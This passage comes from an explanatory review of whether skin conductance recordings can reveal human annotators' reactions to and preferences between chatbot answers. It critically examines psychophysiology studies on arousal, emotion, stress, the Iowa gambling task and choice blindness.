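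These people failed to respond to electric shocks. Many more participants had too few responses to milder stimuli. Only 56 of the 71 responded often enough to the safe picture during learning for the researchers to compare their response patterns across the two occasions, and only 32 did on the second day, when no picture led to a shock. Chatbot answers are probably closer to the safe picture than to a shock, so a study that used them might lose a similar share of its participants.

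Excluding non-responders can also distort the sample. Early research suggested that race might be one reason some people have no measurable response, so Kredlow, Pineles and colleagues (2017) examined data from five fear-conditioning samples in four laboratories. The size of responses also varies with demographics, as Rosenbaum, Bui and colleagues (2015) report in *Demographic factors predict magnitude of conditioned fear*, so researchers sometimes match their groups by age, gender and education. A developer who dropped everyone with a flat recording might end up with annotators who are younger than, or otherwise different from, the people the AI system is meant to serve.

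A more flexible threshold could avoid excluding some of these people. Laboratories usually apply the same minimum, such as 0.05 microsiemens, to every participant. Kleckner, Wormwood and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive thresholding increases ability to detect changes*, propose combining a fixed threshold with one that adapts to the person. According to Northeastern University's summary of the published version, their method takes into account the person's conductance at the start of each rise, and is meant to include more people and increase statistical power.

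Suppose a rise counts only if it is at least 0.01 microsiemens and at least 1% of the conductance where it starts. A rise of 0.03 from a starting level of 2 microsiemens would then count, even though it is below a fixed threshold of 0.05. If the starting level were 10 microsiemens, a rise of 0.06 would pass the fixed threshold but fail the 1% requirement.

The idea doesn't fit well with the model of sweat ducts as resistors in parallel, which suggests that a given rise means much the same at any starting level. It makes more sense for differences between people, if those with low levels also have small responses. But electrical noise doesn't shrink with a person's level, so a lower threshold also lets in more false responses from the people with the weakest signals. Adjusting the threshold also doesn't help with people who had no response.

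### Wristbands and palm electrodes

For annotators who work at home, a wristband would be far more convenient than electrodes taped to the palm. Even in laboratories, hand sensors get in the way of tasks that need both hands, so Gamboa (2025) explored the chest, back and forehead as alternatives in 25 people.

In *A Usability Study of Physiological Measurement in School Using Wearable Sensors*, Thammasan, Stuldreher and colleagues (2020) gave 86 Dutch teenagers a wrist-worn recorder connected to gelled electrodes on the palm, and collected more than 410 hours of data during ordinary school days. The average skin conductance level was 16 microsiemens, considerably higher than other studies had found with dry electrodes on the wrist. The researchers attribute this to the palm's denser sweat glands. They also saw few of the sharp spikes that movement often causes with dry electrodes.

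The wrist and palm were not recorded at the same time, so these results don't show how well a wristband tracks individual responses. A stronger signal at the palm is a good reason to record there, but properly validating a wristband would require comparing both sites on the same person during the same events.

Even with palm electrodes, the recordings needed careful cleaning. Electrodes came loose during the day, and the researchers treated readings below 1 microsiemens as probably invalid. They also found that standard programs gave misleading results at their default settings, partly because of the device's limited resolution. The device divided a range of 2 to 100 microsiemens into 16,384 steps of about 0.006 each, so a program that counts any rise of 0.01 microsiemens can mistake a two-step jump for a response.

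Movement is a common reason for losing data. *Skin Conductance as a Viable Alternative*, a study of whether the signal could help control brain implants, discarded many recordings because of noise and predicts similar contamination in everyday use. Developers also can't assume that a good result for one wearable applies to another. According to Tonello (2026), sensor position, electrode material, sampling frequency and skin contact can significantly change the signal, and researchers have not always reported these details in a standard way.

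### Practice in human-computer interaction

Studies of how people react to chatbots often come from human-computer interaction, a field whose researchers may not be trained in physiology. *A Critique of Electrodermal Activity Practices at CHI* (Babaei, Tag and colleagues, 2021) reviewed papers from CHI, a leading conference in the field, against the established standards of psychophysiology and found severe problems at every stage of the research.

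*How to Conduct an EDA Study*, a set of recommendations published alongside a review, advises using measures of brief responses for separate stimuli that last a few seconds, with rests in between. A chatbot answer that takes half a minute to read doesn't fit that description, so using these measures for it, as one would for a short tone, is a design mistake. The paper also recommends waiting five to ten minutes after applying the electrode gel and checking for drift during long recordings. It warns that the signal is delayed, which makes it a poor choice for systems that must react at once, and that sensors slip when people move about.

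The recommendations probably haven't changed reporting practice much. *Sensing the Body* (Chiossi, Stepanova and colleagues, 2023) argues that reporting guidelines have not significantly improved the methodological detail in papers. But two of the four studies it cites for this appeared before 2021, so they can't show whether researchers ignored the advice of Babaei and colleagues. *PhysioCHI* (Schnizer, Mitrevska and colleagues, 2026) says that the field still lacks shared standards and best practices for physiological signals.

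Both papers propose meetings about these problems, and Benjamin Tag, who co-wrote the 2021 review, also co-wrote both of them. Their authors know the field well but have a reason to stress what is wrong with it. Neither paper repeated the review on newer studies, so they don't show how many recent skin conductance experiments at CHI would meet the standards that the earlier ones failed.

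## Which mental states can be inferred from a response?

A researcher who gives someone an electric shock knows what caused the skin conductance response that follows, but a developer who sees the same response while an annotator reads a chatbot's answer has to infer what the annotator was thinking or feeling. Psychologists have linked skin conductance to arousal, particular emotions, novelty, personal significance, mental effort and stress. Some of these links are well established, but a response is still weak evidence for any one state if many others can also produce it.

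### Arousal and valence

Psychologists often describe a feeling by its arousal (how activated the person is) and its valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the experience is). Being insulted and winning a prize can be equally arousing but have opposite valence. To tell whether an annotator enjoyed an answer, a developer needs to know the valence.

Lang, Greenwald and colleagues (1993), in *Looking at Pictures*, measured people's skin conductance while they viewed photographs that ranged from pleasant to horrible and from dull to exciting. Skin conductance rose more for the exciting pictures, whether people found them pleasant or unpleasant. The researchers ranked each person's pictures by how arousing that person found them, then averaged the results at each rank across people. Across these averages, arousal and skin conductance correlated at 0.81. The correlation would probably be lower for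 one person looking at individual pictures, because averaging removes most of the noise.

In *Emotion and Motivation I* (2001), Bradley, Codispoti and colleagues found that skin conductance responses were largest for erotic pictures and for pictures of threats and mutilated bodies. Skin conductance therefore does little to distinguish delight from disgust. Valence was instead reflected in the muscle that draws the brows together, which became more active for unpleasant pictures and less active for pleasant ones.

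In *Emotional ratings and skin conductance response to visual, auditory and haptic stimuli*, Gatti, Calzolari and colleagues (2018) gave 100 people 20 pictures, 20 sounds and 10 patterns of air pressure, which an ultrasound device created on the palm. To separate arousal from valence, they picked ten of the pictures and ten of the sounds so that, in each set, two were arousing and pleasant, two arousing and unpleasant, two calm and pleasant, two calm and unpleasant, and two neutral. Participants rated their arousal and valence from 0 to 100 after each item.

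These recordings give some idea of how well skin conductance reveals arousal at a particular moment. *Cognitive arousal-based measures quantify insights from self-ratings in response to sensory stimuli* (Oliver, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the 76 usable recordings. The analysis estimated the nerve bursts behind each recording, used them to estimate arousal over time, and flagged the 15 of 50 items at which each person's estimated arousal was highest. The flagged items included half of those the person had rated as highly arousing and about 27% of the rest. Flagging 15 items at random would, on average, include 30% of each group.

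That is only slightly better than chance. A typical participant rated about seven of the 50 items as highly arousing. At these rates, the method would flag three or four of those seven and about 12 of the other 43, so fewer than a quarter of the flagged items would be ones the person had rated as highly arousing. The overall accuracy was 69%, but labelling every item as not highly arousing would have been right for 43 of the 50, or 86%. Even these results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Oliver and colleagues chose each person's cut-off for "highly arousing" to give the best accuracy.

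Another of their tests is closer to comparing two chatbot answers. They sorted the items into high, middle and low arousal by average rating, then checked whether the estimate rose or fell as expected when a person went from an item in one group to an item in another. With the top and bottom fifths as the high and low groups, the estimate moved in the right direction 57.6% of the time, and 62.2% when the move was directly between high and low, compared with 50% for guessing. The items included a recorded scream, and most pairs of chatbot answers probably differ less in arousal than a scream and an abstract painting.

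The puffs of air also complicate the link with arousal. In the first two seconds, they set off more nerve bursts than the sounds or pictures did, yet 93% of participants gave the sounds their highest average arousal ratings. Oliver and colleagues suspect that the puffs' short duration or how the device delivered them may explain this.

### Distinct emotions

Arousal and valence are coarse measures, and a developer might prefer to know whether an annotator was angry at a false claim or amused by a joke. According to some theories of emotion, each emotion has its own bodily pattern, so bodily measurements could tell them apart.

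Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018) tested that prediction in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, a meta-analysis of 202 studies that induced emotions in healthy adults and recorded activity in the involuntary nervous system. The emotions changed the measurements, but not in patterns that clearly distinguished one emotion from another. Results for the same emotion also varied considerably between studies, and the method of inducing it, such as films or imagined scenes, explained little of that variation. A laboratory might still tell two emotions apart under its own fixed conditions, but a developer who bought an "anger detector" trained elsewhere would be relying on a consistent pattern for anger that the meta-analysis did not find. Skin conductance alone provides even less information than the several signals measured in those studies.

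An experiment with more immersive material didn't do better. *Translating Emotions to Annotations* (Singh, Budhiraja and colleagues, 2025) showed 37 people virtual reality videos of up to three minutes, chosen to cover all four combinations of high and low arousal and valence. They included a roller coaster ride, a kidnapping, puppies and a quiet forest. People's ratings differed between the categories in the expected directions, but neither average skin conductance nor a measure of variation in heart rate differed significantly between high and low arousal, between pleasant and unpleasant videos, or among the four combinations.

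The failure to separate high from low arousal is surprising after the picture studies, but the analysis may explain it. Singh and colleagues averaged skin conductance over each video, which mostly measures the slow level and can hide a few brief responses. They also compared the categories with a test meant for separate groups of people, although each person had watched videos from every category, so differences between people's levels counted as noise. The study is therefore weak evidence that the videos had no effect on skin conductance at the palm, and better evidence that a simple average, which is tempting to use for a long chatbot answer because it is easy to compute, can miss differences that people readily report.

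### Agreement with what people report

Researchers usually judge a bodily measure of feeling by comparing it with what people say they feel. *The 'Threat of Scream' paradigm*, by Beaurenaut, Tokarski and colleagues (2020), did so for anxiety. For an hour, participants alternated between blocks in which they might hear a scream at any moment and blocks in which they knew they would not. They rated their anxiety at the end of every block, and the researchers recorded their skin conductance level throughout. The researchers excluded the moments around the screams from the analysis so that the level would reflect the threat of a scream rather than the sound of one.

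The threat raised both anxiety and skin conductance. In the first experiment, with 26 people, average anxiety was 38 out of 100 in the threat blocks and 23 in the safe ones. Skin conductance differed between the two within seconds of the start of a block, well before the first scream. A second experiment with 33 people gave similar results.

Skin conductance and reported anxiety were only weakly correlated within each person. The correlation across a person's blocks averaged 0.21 in the first experiment and 0.33 in the second, which means that one measure accounted for about 4% and 11% of the variation in the other, respectively. Beaurenaut and colleagues describe these associations as medium and large, but their effect sizes (0.56 and 0.97) measure how consistently the correlation was above zero from person to person, which can be high even when the correlation is weak.

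The correlation may be even lower than 0.21 in AI feedback. The blocks were designed to differ sharply, and much of the correlation could come from the difference between threat and safety blocks. It doesn't show that, among the threat blocks alone, people sweated more in the ones that made them more anxious. On the other hand, each person gave only about ten ratings, and error in the ratings and the recordings would hide some of the true relationship.

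Over the hour of the second experiment, the gap in reported anxiety between threat and safe blocks narrowed, while the gap in skin conductance did not change significantly. Perhaps people became less anxious while their bodies kept responding to the threat, or they got used to the rating scale; the correlation can't be used to tell which.

People's ratings are also imperfect measures of what they feel. When Singh and colleagues interviewed their participants, some had reasoned that an earthquake is bad, so their rating should be negative. Others couldn't put a mixture of fear and excitement on a single scale. Such ratings partly describe the video instead of the viewer's feelings, so a bodily signal could disagree with them and still be correct. Researchers who use skin conductance to check annotators hope to benefit from this. But low agreement between skin conductance and ratings supports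 that hope only if other evidence shows that skin conductance was more accurate where they disagreed.

### Novelty and personal significance

People also produce skin conductance responses to things that are merely new. These are part of the orienting response, the changes in behaviour and body that follow a new event or a change in the surroundings. The orienting response weakens as the event repeats, and it is stronger when the event matters to the person.

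Investigators can use that second property to find out whether someone recognises a detail of a crime. In the concealed information test, the examiner asks what weapon the attacker used, then names several, including the correct one. All of them should be about equally significant to an innocent person. Someone who knows which weapon was used tends to respond more strongly to it, even without speaking.

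Skin conductance does not seem to react to lying, even though the test resembles lie detection. *Orienting versus inhibition* (klein Selle, Suchotzki and colleagues, 2023) used a card game to separate recognition from concealment. In each of eight rounds, participants chose one of six cards and decided whether to hide or reveal their choice. They then watched cards appear one at a time, 14 to 18 seconds apart. They earned a euro each time they succeeded in hiding or revealing their card, so they had a reason to let their bodies react when they wanted to reveal it.

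In the 34 people with usable recordings, skin conductance rose more for the chosen card whether they were hiding it or revealing it. The effect size was 0.50 for hiding and 2.11 for revealing, the opposite of what a lie detector should show. klein Selle and colleagues think that people picked more memorable cards to reveal, and participants did rate those cards as more significant. In two earlier experiments, where people hid or revealed exactly the same information, the two effects were similar. Heart rate slowed only when people tried to hide the card, probably because they were trying to suppress their reaction.

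Skin conductance may also rise before a decision, although the evidence is inconsistent. *Hide or Seek?*, an experiment with 38 students, found larger anticipatory responses when people decided to conceal information than when they decided to reveal it. The 2023 card-game study found no significant difference at that stage.

The cards were plain coloured shapes that meant nothing to participants until they picked one. If picking a card is enough to make it significant, many features of a chatbot's answer could be significant to an annotator for reasons unrelated to the answer's quality. An annotator may respond to the name of their home town, a disease that runs in the family or a phrase they remember from the previous answer. Surprise raises the same problem, because an unexpected fact might be the best thing in an answer or a fabrication.

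Recognition could still be useful, because a version of the concealed information test might help settle whether Wu's annotators noticed the swapped answers at some level. The annotator would see a mix of short extracts from the chosen answer, the rejected answer and text they had never read. Larger responses to the chosen extracts than to the rejected ones would suggest that the annotator retained some memory of the choice. They would not show that the choice was good, or even that the annotator had liked the answer, since the card players responded strongly to cards they had picked for tactical reasons.

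### Effort and stress

Judging answers also takes effort, and people sweat when they work hard or feel rushed. Liu, Chiossi and colleagues (2026) studied this in a setting close to annotation in *Physiological and Behavioral Modeling of Stress and Cognitive Load*. Twenty-nine people answered 48 multiple-choice questions on a web page, half of them easy and half difficult. Half of the questions had a 15-second countdown. The researchers recorded skin conductance, heartbeat, eye movements and mouse movements, and participants rated the difficulty and stress after each question.

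Skin conductance level was higher under time pressure and when people reported stress, which suggests that it tracked stress reasonably well in this experiment. But it was lower when people reported difficulty, by about as much as it was higher when they reported stress (13.3 and 13.2 in the device's units). The two effects would roughly cancel for a question that felt both hard and stressful. Some of the drop may be drift, because people spent longer on difficult questions.

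The number of responses seemed to show the opposite pattern, rising with difficulty and falling under time pressure. Time on the question probably explains most of this. People spent about 2.6 seconds longer on difficult questions and 4.1 seconds less with a countdown. The count rose by an estimated 0.66 and fell by an estimated 0.98, almost in proportion to those changes in time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their counts probably correlate with the time taken.

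Their count also looks more like noise than real skin conductance responses. Their model estimates about ten responses per question, and the average question took about 13 seconds, so the rate is roughly 46 a minute. That is twice the rate Braithwaite and colleagues give for highly aroused people. The paper describes a filter that removes everything slower than three cycles per second, which would remove nearly all of a genuine response, though this may be an error in the write-up.

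The researchers then trained models on all the signals to recognise four reported states: relaxed or stressed, on a question that felt easy or difficult. The best model was right 52% of the time, or 46% on people it had not been trained on. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, but always naming the most common state would do better if the states were not equally common. The best model scored only 0.35 out of 1 on a measure that weights the four states equally, or 0.32 for new people, so it probably did badly on the rarer states.

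An analysis of the model ranked skin conductance level as the most important signal for telling "relaxed and difficult" from "stressed and easy". This is the best evidence in the study that skin conductance adds information to mouse and timing data, because those two states can look alike from the outside. But the ranking only shows how much the model relied on each signal, and doesn't measure how much worse it would do without one. If two signals carry the same information, a model can rely heavily on one and still lose almost no accuracy when it is removed. The direct test is to retrain the model without skin conductance and compare the accuracy on new people.

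A follow-up, *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026), used skin conductance to decide when to offer help. In the study, 32 people answered similar questions while a program monitored their skin conductance level and use of the mouse. The program calculated a mental overload score from each signal, and both scores included the question's known difficulty. If the higher score exceeded a threshold, the program offered an explanation written by a language model.

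After each question, the program adjusted the threshold. If a person got a question wrong without an offer of help, the threshold fell by four steps so that help would come sooner next time. If the person declined help and got the question right, the threshold rose by four steps. The researchers compared this rule with its reverse and with random changes to the threshold.

| Threshold rule | Correctly judged whether people wanted help | Questions people got right |
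|---|---|---|
| Normal | 61% | 62% |
| Random | 48% | 55% |
| Reversed | 43% | 51% |

The normal rule clearly helped, but the table can't show whether skin conductance contributed, because the program used the same sensors in all three conditions. The improvement came from adjusting the threshold based on the person's earlier results and reactions to offers of help, which a program without sensors could also do. And 61% is not very high for a yes-or-no judgement, given that the program also had information about how difficult each question was.

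Liu, Karoui and colleagues suggest that a moderate rise in skin conductance may indicate productive effort, while a sharp or prolonged rise indicates unproductive stress, but their experiment did not test this. A sharp rise could also follow a sudden insight, a cough or an irritating pop-up.

### Working back from the response

The suggestion about sharp rises depends on inferring a mental state from a signal, which *Inferring Psychological Significance From Physiological Signals* (Cacioppo and Tassinary, 1990) examines. Experiments usually show that a state causes a signal. For example, researchers make people anxious and their skin conductance rises. To use the signal as evidence, one needs to know the reverse, that a rise in skin conductance means the person is anxious. The experiment doesn't show this, because something other than anxiety may also raise skin conductance.

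Cacioppo and Tassinary classify signals by whether more than one mental state can produce them, and by whether the link between state and signal holds in every situation or only in a particular one.

| | One state produces the signal | Several states can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| In a particular situation | Marker | Outcome |
| In every situation | Invariant | Concomitant |

In the card game, a larger skin conductance response is close to a marker of recognition, because the cards differ in little else that matters to the player. When someone reads a chatbot's answer, the same response is only an outcome, because it might come from pleasure, annoyance, surprise, effort or a deep breath.

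Bayes' rule shows how much an ambiguous signal is worth. Suppose annotators have a strong reaction to 30% of answers and are indifferent to the rest. Suppose also that a response occurs in 60% of strong reactions and 30% of indifferent ones. Out of 100 answers, 30 cause a strong reaction and 18 of those come with a response. The other 70 leave the annotator indifferent, but 21 of them come with a response too. The probability that a response reflects a strong reaction is:

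P(strong | response) = 18 / (18 + 21) ≈ 0.46

A response raises the probability from 30% to 46%, but indifference is still more likely. Without a response, the probability falls to 12 / (12 + 49), or about 20%.

A response multiplies the odds of a strong reaction by the ratio of the two rates, 60% to 30%, so the odds double from 3:7 to 6:7. These rates are invented, but they are not unduly pessimistic. In the results of Oliver and colleagues, the method flagged 50% of the arousing items and 27.3% of the others. That ratio is 1.8, so a flag would raise the probability from 30% to 44%.

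The result also depends on how common strong reactions are. If only 5% of answers cause one, a skin conductance response with the original rates raises the probability of a strong reaction to less than 10%. Strong reactions are probably similarly rare for most everyday requests. If 60% of answers cause a strong reaction, as they might in a batch of deliberately shocking material, the probability after a response is 75%. A developer could therefore find that the method works quite well on shocking material, but much less well when annotators move on to everyday requests, such as those about recipes and spreadsheets.

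A skin conductance response is weaker evidence of a strong reaction when the answer takes longer to read. A person with two spontaneous responses a minute has a 63% chance of at least one during 30 seconds of reading, even when indifferent. If a strong reaction causes an additional response 60% of the time, the chance of at least one response is 1 − 0.37 × 0.4, or about 85%. The likelihood ratio is only 0.85 / 0.63, or 1.35, so a response raises the probability of a strong reaction from 30% to 37%.

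None of these calculations separates liking from disliking. For example, the strong reactions might consist of 20% liking and 10% disliking, each producing a response 60% of the time.

| Reaction | Before the recording | After a response | After no response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong liking | 20% | 31% | 13% |
| Strong disliking | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| Indifference | 70% | 54% | 80% |

Liking is twice as likely as disliking in every column. The response changes the probability that the annotator had a strong reaction, but not the ratio of liking to disliking. Reducing noise with better electrodes or more annotators would not change this. The response could help distinguish liking from disliking only if one produced responses more often than the other. That may be true for some material, for instance if bad answers upset people more than good ones please them, but a developer would have to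 establish it for the answers in question.

### Controlled tasks and combined signals

Researchers can narrow down the cause of a response by designing the task to rule out most of the alternatives and measuring further signals to separate those that remain. In the card game, the cards were alike, people sat silently, and long gaps kept the responses apart, so the extra response to the chosen card was very probably due to its significance. Heart rate then helped to distinguish people who were hiding the card from people who were not.

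A developer could borrow this approach by taking one answer and changing a single sentence, for example from a plain refusal to a rude one. If annotators who read the rude version respond more on average, the sentence is the likely cause. This works well for testing whether rudeness affects readers. It is much less useful for ordinary preference labels, because two chatbot answers usually differ in length, tone, content and accuracy. An annotator's response to one answer could come from any of these differences, and the developer can't remove them without removing what the annotator is supposed to compare.

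Combining signals is more promising, provided they carry different information. In the invented example, suppose a second signal is also twice as common in strong reactions. If the two signals are independent within each kind of reaction, seeing both multiplies the odds of a strong reaction by four and raises its probability from 30% to 63%. If the second signal always accompanies the first, the probability stays at 46%, the same as with the first signal alone. Pupil size may be closer to the second case. In the card game, pupil size and skin conductance both reacted more strongly to the chosen card when people were revealing it, and klein Selle and colleagues attribute both effects to orienting.

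Brow muscle activity would be a better measure to combine with skin conductance, since it follows valence. An annotator who frowns and sweats at an answer probably dislikes it, though people also frown when they concentrate. But the frown would then indicate the direction of the preference, and skin conductance would add at most an indication of its strength. The same is true if the developer combines skin conductance with the annotator's own choice, which already shows which answer they preferred. Annotators can also report the strength of a preference on a scale, so skin conductance would be worth recording only if it improved on that scale.

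## Does skin conductance predict what people choose?

If an annotator's skin conductance response reliably predicted their choice, a developer would not need to know which mental state caused the response. The best-known evidence on prediction comes from a card game unrelated to AI. Psychologists still disagree about whether the body reacts to a bad option before the person knows it is bad.

### The Iowa gambling task

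In the Iowa gambling task, a player starts with $2,000 in play money and draws cards one at a time from four decks. Every card wins the player some money, and some also carry a penalty. The player doesn't know how large or frequent the penalties are, or that the game ends after 100 cards.

| | Decks A and B | Decks C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Win on each card | $100 | $50 |
| Total penalties per ten cards | $1,250 | $250 |
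| Net result per ten cards | −$250 | +$250 |

Antoine Bechara and colleagues reported their best-known results with this game in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997). They measured skin conductance responses in the five seconds before each draw. After 20 cards, and every ten cards after that, they paused the game to ask players what they knew and how they felt about it. While they still couldn't say which decks were good, healthy players began to respond more strongly before drawing from the bad decks, A and B, and to favour the good ones. On average, they voiced a hunch around card 50 and could explain the game around card 80.

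The researchers also tested people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. These patients showed no anticipatory responses and played badly, even though several worked out which decks were bad.

Bechara and colleagues took this as support for Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, people's emotional reactions to past outcomes return as bodily signals when they consider a similar option, and these signals steer them towards or away from it. If the same thing happens when people judge AI answers, an annotator's skin conductance might change in response to a flawed answer before the annotator can say what is wrong with it.

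But the responses didn't show which deck a player preferred at that moment. The larger ones came before draws from a bad deck, and the player then drew from that deck anyway. A developer who treated a large response as a sign of rejection would have correctly identified the deck as bad but wrongly concluded that the player would avoid it. The 1997 experiment linked skin conductance to how good the deck was. The researchers knew this because they had set the payoffs, but two answers to a question about a business plan have no set payoffs.

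### What the players already knew

Open-ended questions such as "Tell me all you know" can miss knowledge that people hold only tentatively. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, therefore had 20 students play the game with the original questions and another 20 with a much more detailed questionnaire. It asked players to rate each deck, to name the one deck they would keep if they could use no other, and to estimate each deck's wins and penalties. From the estimates, the researchers calculated what each player should have expected from a deck:

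expected result per card = win − (cards in ten with a penalty / 10) × average penalty

A player who thought that a deck paid $100 a card, with an average penalty of $250 on half its cards, should have expected to lose $25 per card (100 − 0.5 × 250 = −25). That is the true long-run average for decks A and B.

Maia and McClelland also changed the definition of good play. The cards come in a fixed order, and the $100 decks are ahead early in the game, so a player who favours deck A at that point is using the evidence sensibly. The researchers therefore counted a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks with the best average results for that player up to then.

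Most players given the detailed questionnaire could identify a good deck every time Maia and McClelland asked, starting after 20 cards. They tended to show this knowledge more reliably in their answers than in their play. Nearly everyone who played well could give figures that justified it, and one of the few exceptions seemed to be playing at random. With the original questions, the researchers reproduced the statistically significant results of 1997. They also point out that the 1997 evidence that players chose well before they had any hunch was not statistically significant.

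Detailed questions might have prompted players to work out things they would otherwise have missed. The two groups played about equally well, which is evidence against this, though 20 people per group is too few to rule out a modest effect. More seriously, Maia and McClelland didn't record skin conductance, so they can't show whether their players' knowledge came before or after the bodily response.

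Bechara, Damasio and colleagues accept in their 2005 reply, *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, that players know more than the researchers had thought. They argue that this doesn't undermine the hypothesis, which says that emotional signals help people decide whether or not they also know the facts. Their best evidence is the patients who understood the game, had no anticipatory responses and still chose badly. If knowledge were enough to cause the responses, these patients should have had them.

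That is a good argument against the view that knowing a deck is bad automatically makes the palms sweat. It is weaker evidence that skin conductance responses guide choices, because one brain injury could separately impair a person's decisions and their ability to sweat in response to what they know.

A developer does not need to settle that dispute, because the more useful result is that people reported knowledge when asked better questions that they had not reported when asked vaguer ones. If annotators can say what is wrong with an answer when asked carefully, improving the questionnaire is probably cheaper than recording skin conductance.

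### A small and inconsistent effect

Many laboratories have since repeated the task with sensors. Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, reviewed 20 studies of 1,364 healthy people. Across 15 studies, players with larger anticipatory responses tended to do better, with a correlation of 0.22. Across eight studies, responses were larger before draws from bad decks than from good ones, but the effect was equivalent to a correlation of only 0.10. Squaring these correlations gives about 5% and 1% of the variation. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers think journals probably favoured positive results. Only four of the 20 studies reported using a standard procedure for measuring skin conductance.

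The correlation of 0.22 compares one player with another, so it doesn't show which card a given player will draw. The comparison between decks is closer to what a developer needs. An effect of 0.10 corresponds to a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. If responses follow normal distributions with equal spread, a response before a bad draw would be larger than one before a good draw about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure would probably be lower for single draws, because researchers usually average each player's responses over many draws.

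Individual studies also differ on which responses matter. According to Simonovic and colleagues, Suzuki and colleagues found that reactions to the result of a draw influenced performance more than anticipatory responses did, while Carter and Smith-Pasqualini found the reverse. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* reports two further experiments. In the first, conductance was higher after losses, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how far the game had progressed. In the second, conductance was higher after gains.

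The bad decks also have larger wins and larger penalties than the good ones, so a response before drawing from them might reflect the higher stakes rather than how bad the deck is. Simonovic and colleagues cite an experiment by Tomb and colleagues that linked larger anticipatory responses to the good decks, which suggests that either kind of deck can produce the larger response. If so, a rule learned from one set of options could fail on another.

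Timing may create some of the effect too. According to *Electrophysiological Measurement of Emotion and Somatic State Affecting Ambiguity Decision*, researchers usually score the five seconds before a choice and the five seconds after its result, with six seconds between trials. If a player draws a card six seconds after seeing the previous result, four of the five seconds before the draw also fall in the window after that result. A player who draws several cards in a row from a bad deck could therefore appear to be anticipating a penalty while still reacting to the last one.

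### A condescending doctor

Bamshad, Xie and colleagues (2025) used a task closer to judging written answers than drawing cards is. In *Exposure to subtle dominance cues activates the stress response and affects decision-making*, students read short dialogues in which a doctor answered a patient's questions. There were three pairs of doctors. Both doctors in a pair gave the same advice, but one used the words "simple" and "obviously", which made the advice sound condescending. In two of the pairs, each doctor also had a photograph of a woman with either a dominant-looking or a trustworthy-looking face.

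The students rated each doctor and said how likely they were to take the medicine the doctor prescribed. They then chose which doctor in the pair they preferred, and said how much they would pay and how far they would travel to see each one. This study did measure preference, and between 83% and 89% of the 138 students chose the doctor who left out the condescending words.

On average, condescending wording made students less willing to take the medicine, but a dominant-looking face made them more willing. Some students said the condescending doctor was rude but clear and knowledgeable. A bodily reaction to rudeness would therefore be a poor predictor of whether a reader will accept the advice.

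The students produced more skin conductance responses while reading and rating the condescending doctors, and also spent longer doing so. The next table shows the estimated effects on both the number of responses and the time spent.

| Comparison | Effect on responses | Effect on time | Responses per extra minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condescending v. neutral wording | +0.59 | +4.9 seconds | 7.2 |
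| Dominant face v. no face | +0.96 | +8.4 seconds | 6.9 |
| Trustworthy face v. no face | −0.82 | −6.5 seconds | 7.5 |

The last column is nearly constant, as one would expect if the students produced about seven responses a minute whatever they were reading and had more time in some conditions. The height of the responses didn't differ between the types of dialogue. Bamshad and colleagues interpret the higher counts as greater arousal, but time alone seems to explain them about as well.

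Time explains less of the difference in responses when the students considered the medicine. With a dominant-looking doctor, the students had fewer responses after condescending wording than after neutral wording, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the students felt calmer. The effect of condescending wording was about 2.5 responses and 7.7 seconds lower with this doctor than in the dialogues with no face. At seven responses a minute, the difference in time would account for a little over a third of the difference in responses.

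These skin conductance results come from only 39 of the 138 students. The researchers excluded the other 99, despite acceptable signal quality, because they had few or no skin conductance responses in the relevant parts of the survey. Selecting the people who respond most is reasonable for studying how strong reactions work, but a developer who did the same would have no skin conductance evidence for 72% of the annotators.

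Bamshad and colleagues also did not test whether a student's own responses predicted that student's choice. They compared average responses to different kinds of dialogue. Most students agreed about which doctor was better, so a program that always picked the doctor who didn't use the condescending words would be right at least 83% of the time without any sensor. To improve on that, skin conductance would have to identify the minority who preferred the other doctor.

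### Swapped choices and the pupil

Wu's annotators objected to few of the swapped answers, but some may have noticed a swap and said nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) investigated this possibility in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* by measuring pupil size, which increases when something surprises people.

In the first experiment, 41 people saw 30 pairs of colour photographs and picked the more beautiful one in each pair. After some choices, the computer showed the selected photograph again for five seconds, and the participant then explained the choice aloud. Eight times, it showed the rejected photograph instead. At the end, the researchers told participants about the swaps and asked them to find the swapped pairs on a sheet showing all 30. In a second experiment, 23 people chose between black-and-white photographs of women's faces.

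| | Colour photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps that people reported immediately | 56% | 60% |
| Unreported swaps that people identified afterwards | 83% | 29% |
| Accuracy of telling swapped from unswapped trials by pupil size | 65.5% | 60.8% |

Picking out a swapped pair afterwards doesn't prove that the person noticed the swap when it happened. Someone who remembers choosing the lake and then talking about the mountain can work out that there was a swap. People may also agree with a leading question. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) swapped faces for 32 people, who reported only 17% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers told them that one group had seen swaps and another had not, 26 of the 32 placed themselves in the group with swaps. But all 32 had seen swaps, so there is no way to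 tell how many were guessing.

Grassi and colleagues have better evidence. With the colour photographs, their participants wrongly picked out only about 3% of the pairs that the computer had not swapped. Before the researchers revealed anything, 30 of the 41 participants mentioned the swaps when asked whether they had noticed anything special. Nine of the ten people who never objected during the experiment said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it.

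Pupils also widened more when the wrong photograph appeared, whether or not the person reported the swap. The researchers matched the brightness of the pictures, so lighting probably doesn't explain this. An earlier team also found wider pupils at unreported swaps, but attributed them to mental effort and thought that the participants were unaware of the change. Grassi and colleagues favour surprise, because so many of their participants said that they had noticed. Surprise seems the right explanation for most of the colour photographs, but it is less certain for the faces, where pupils widened even at swaps that people neither reported nor identified later. Those people may have noticed and then forgotten, or their pupils may have reacted to a mismatch that they never became aware of.

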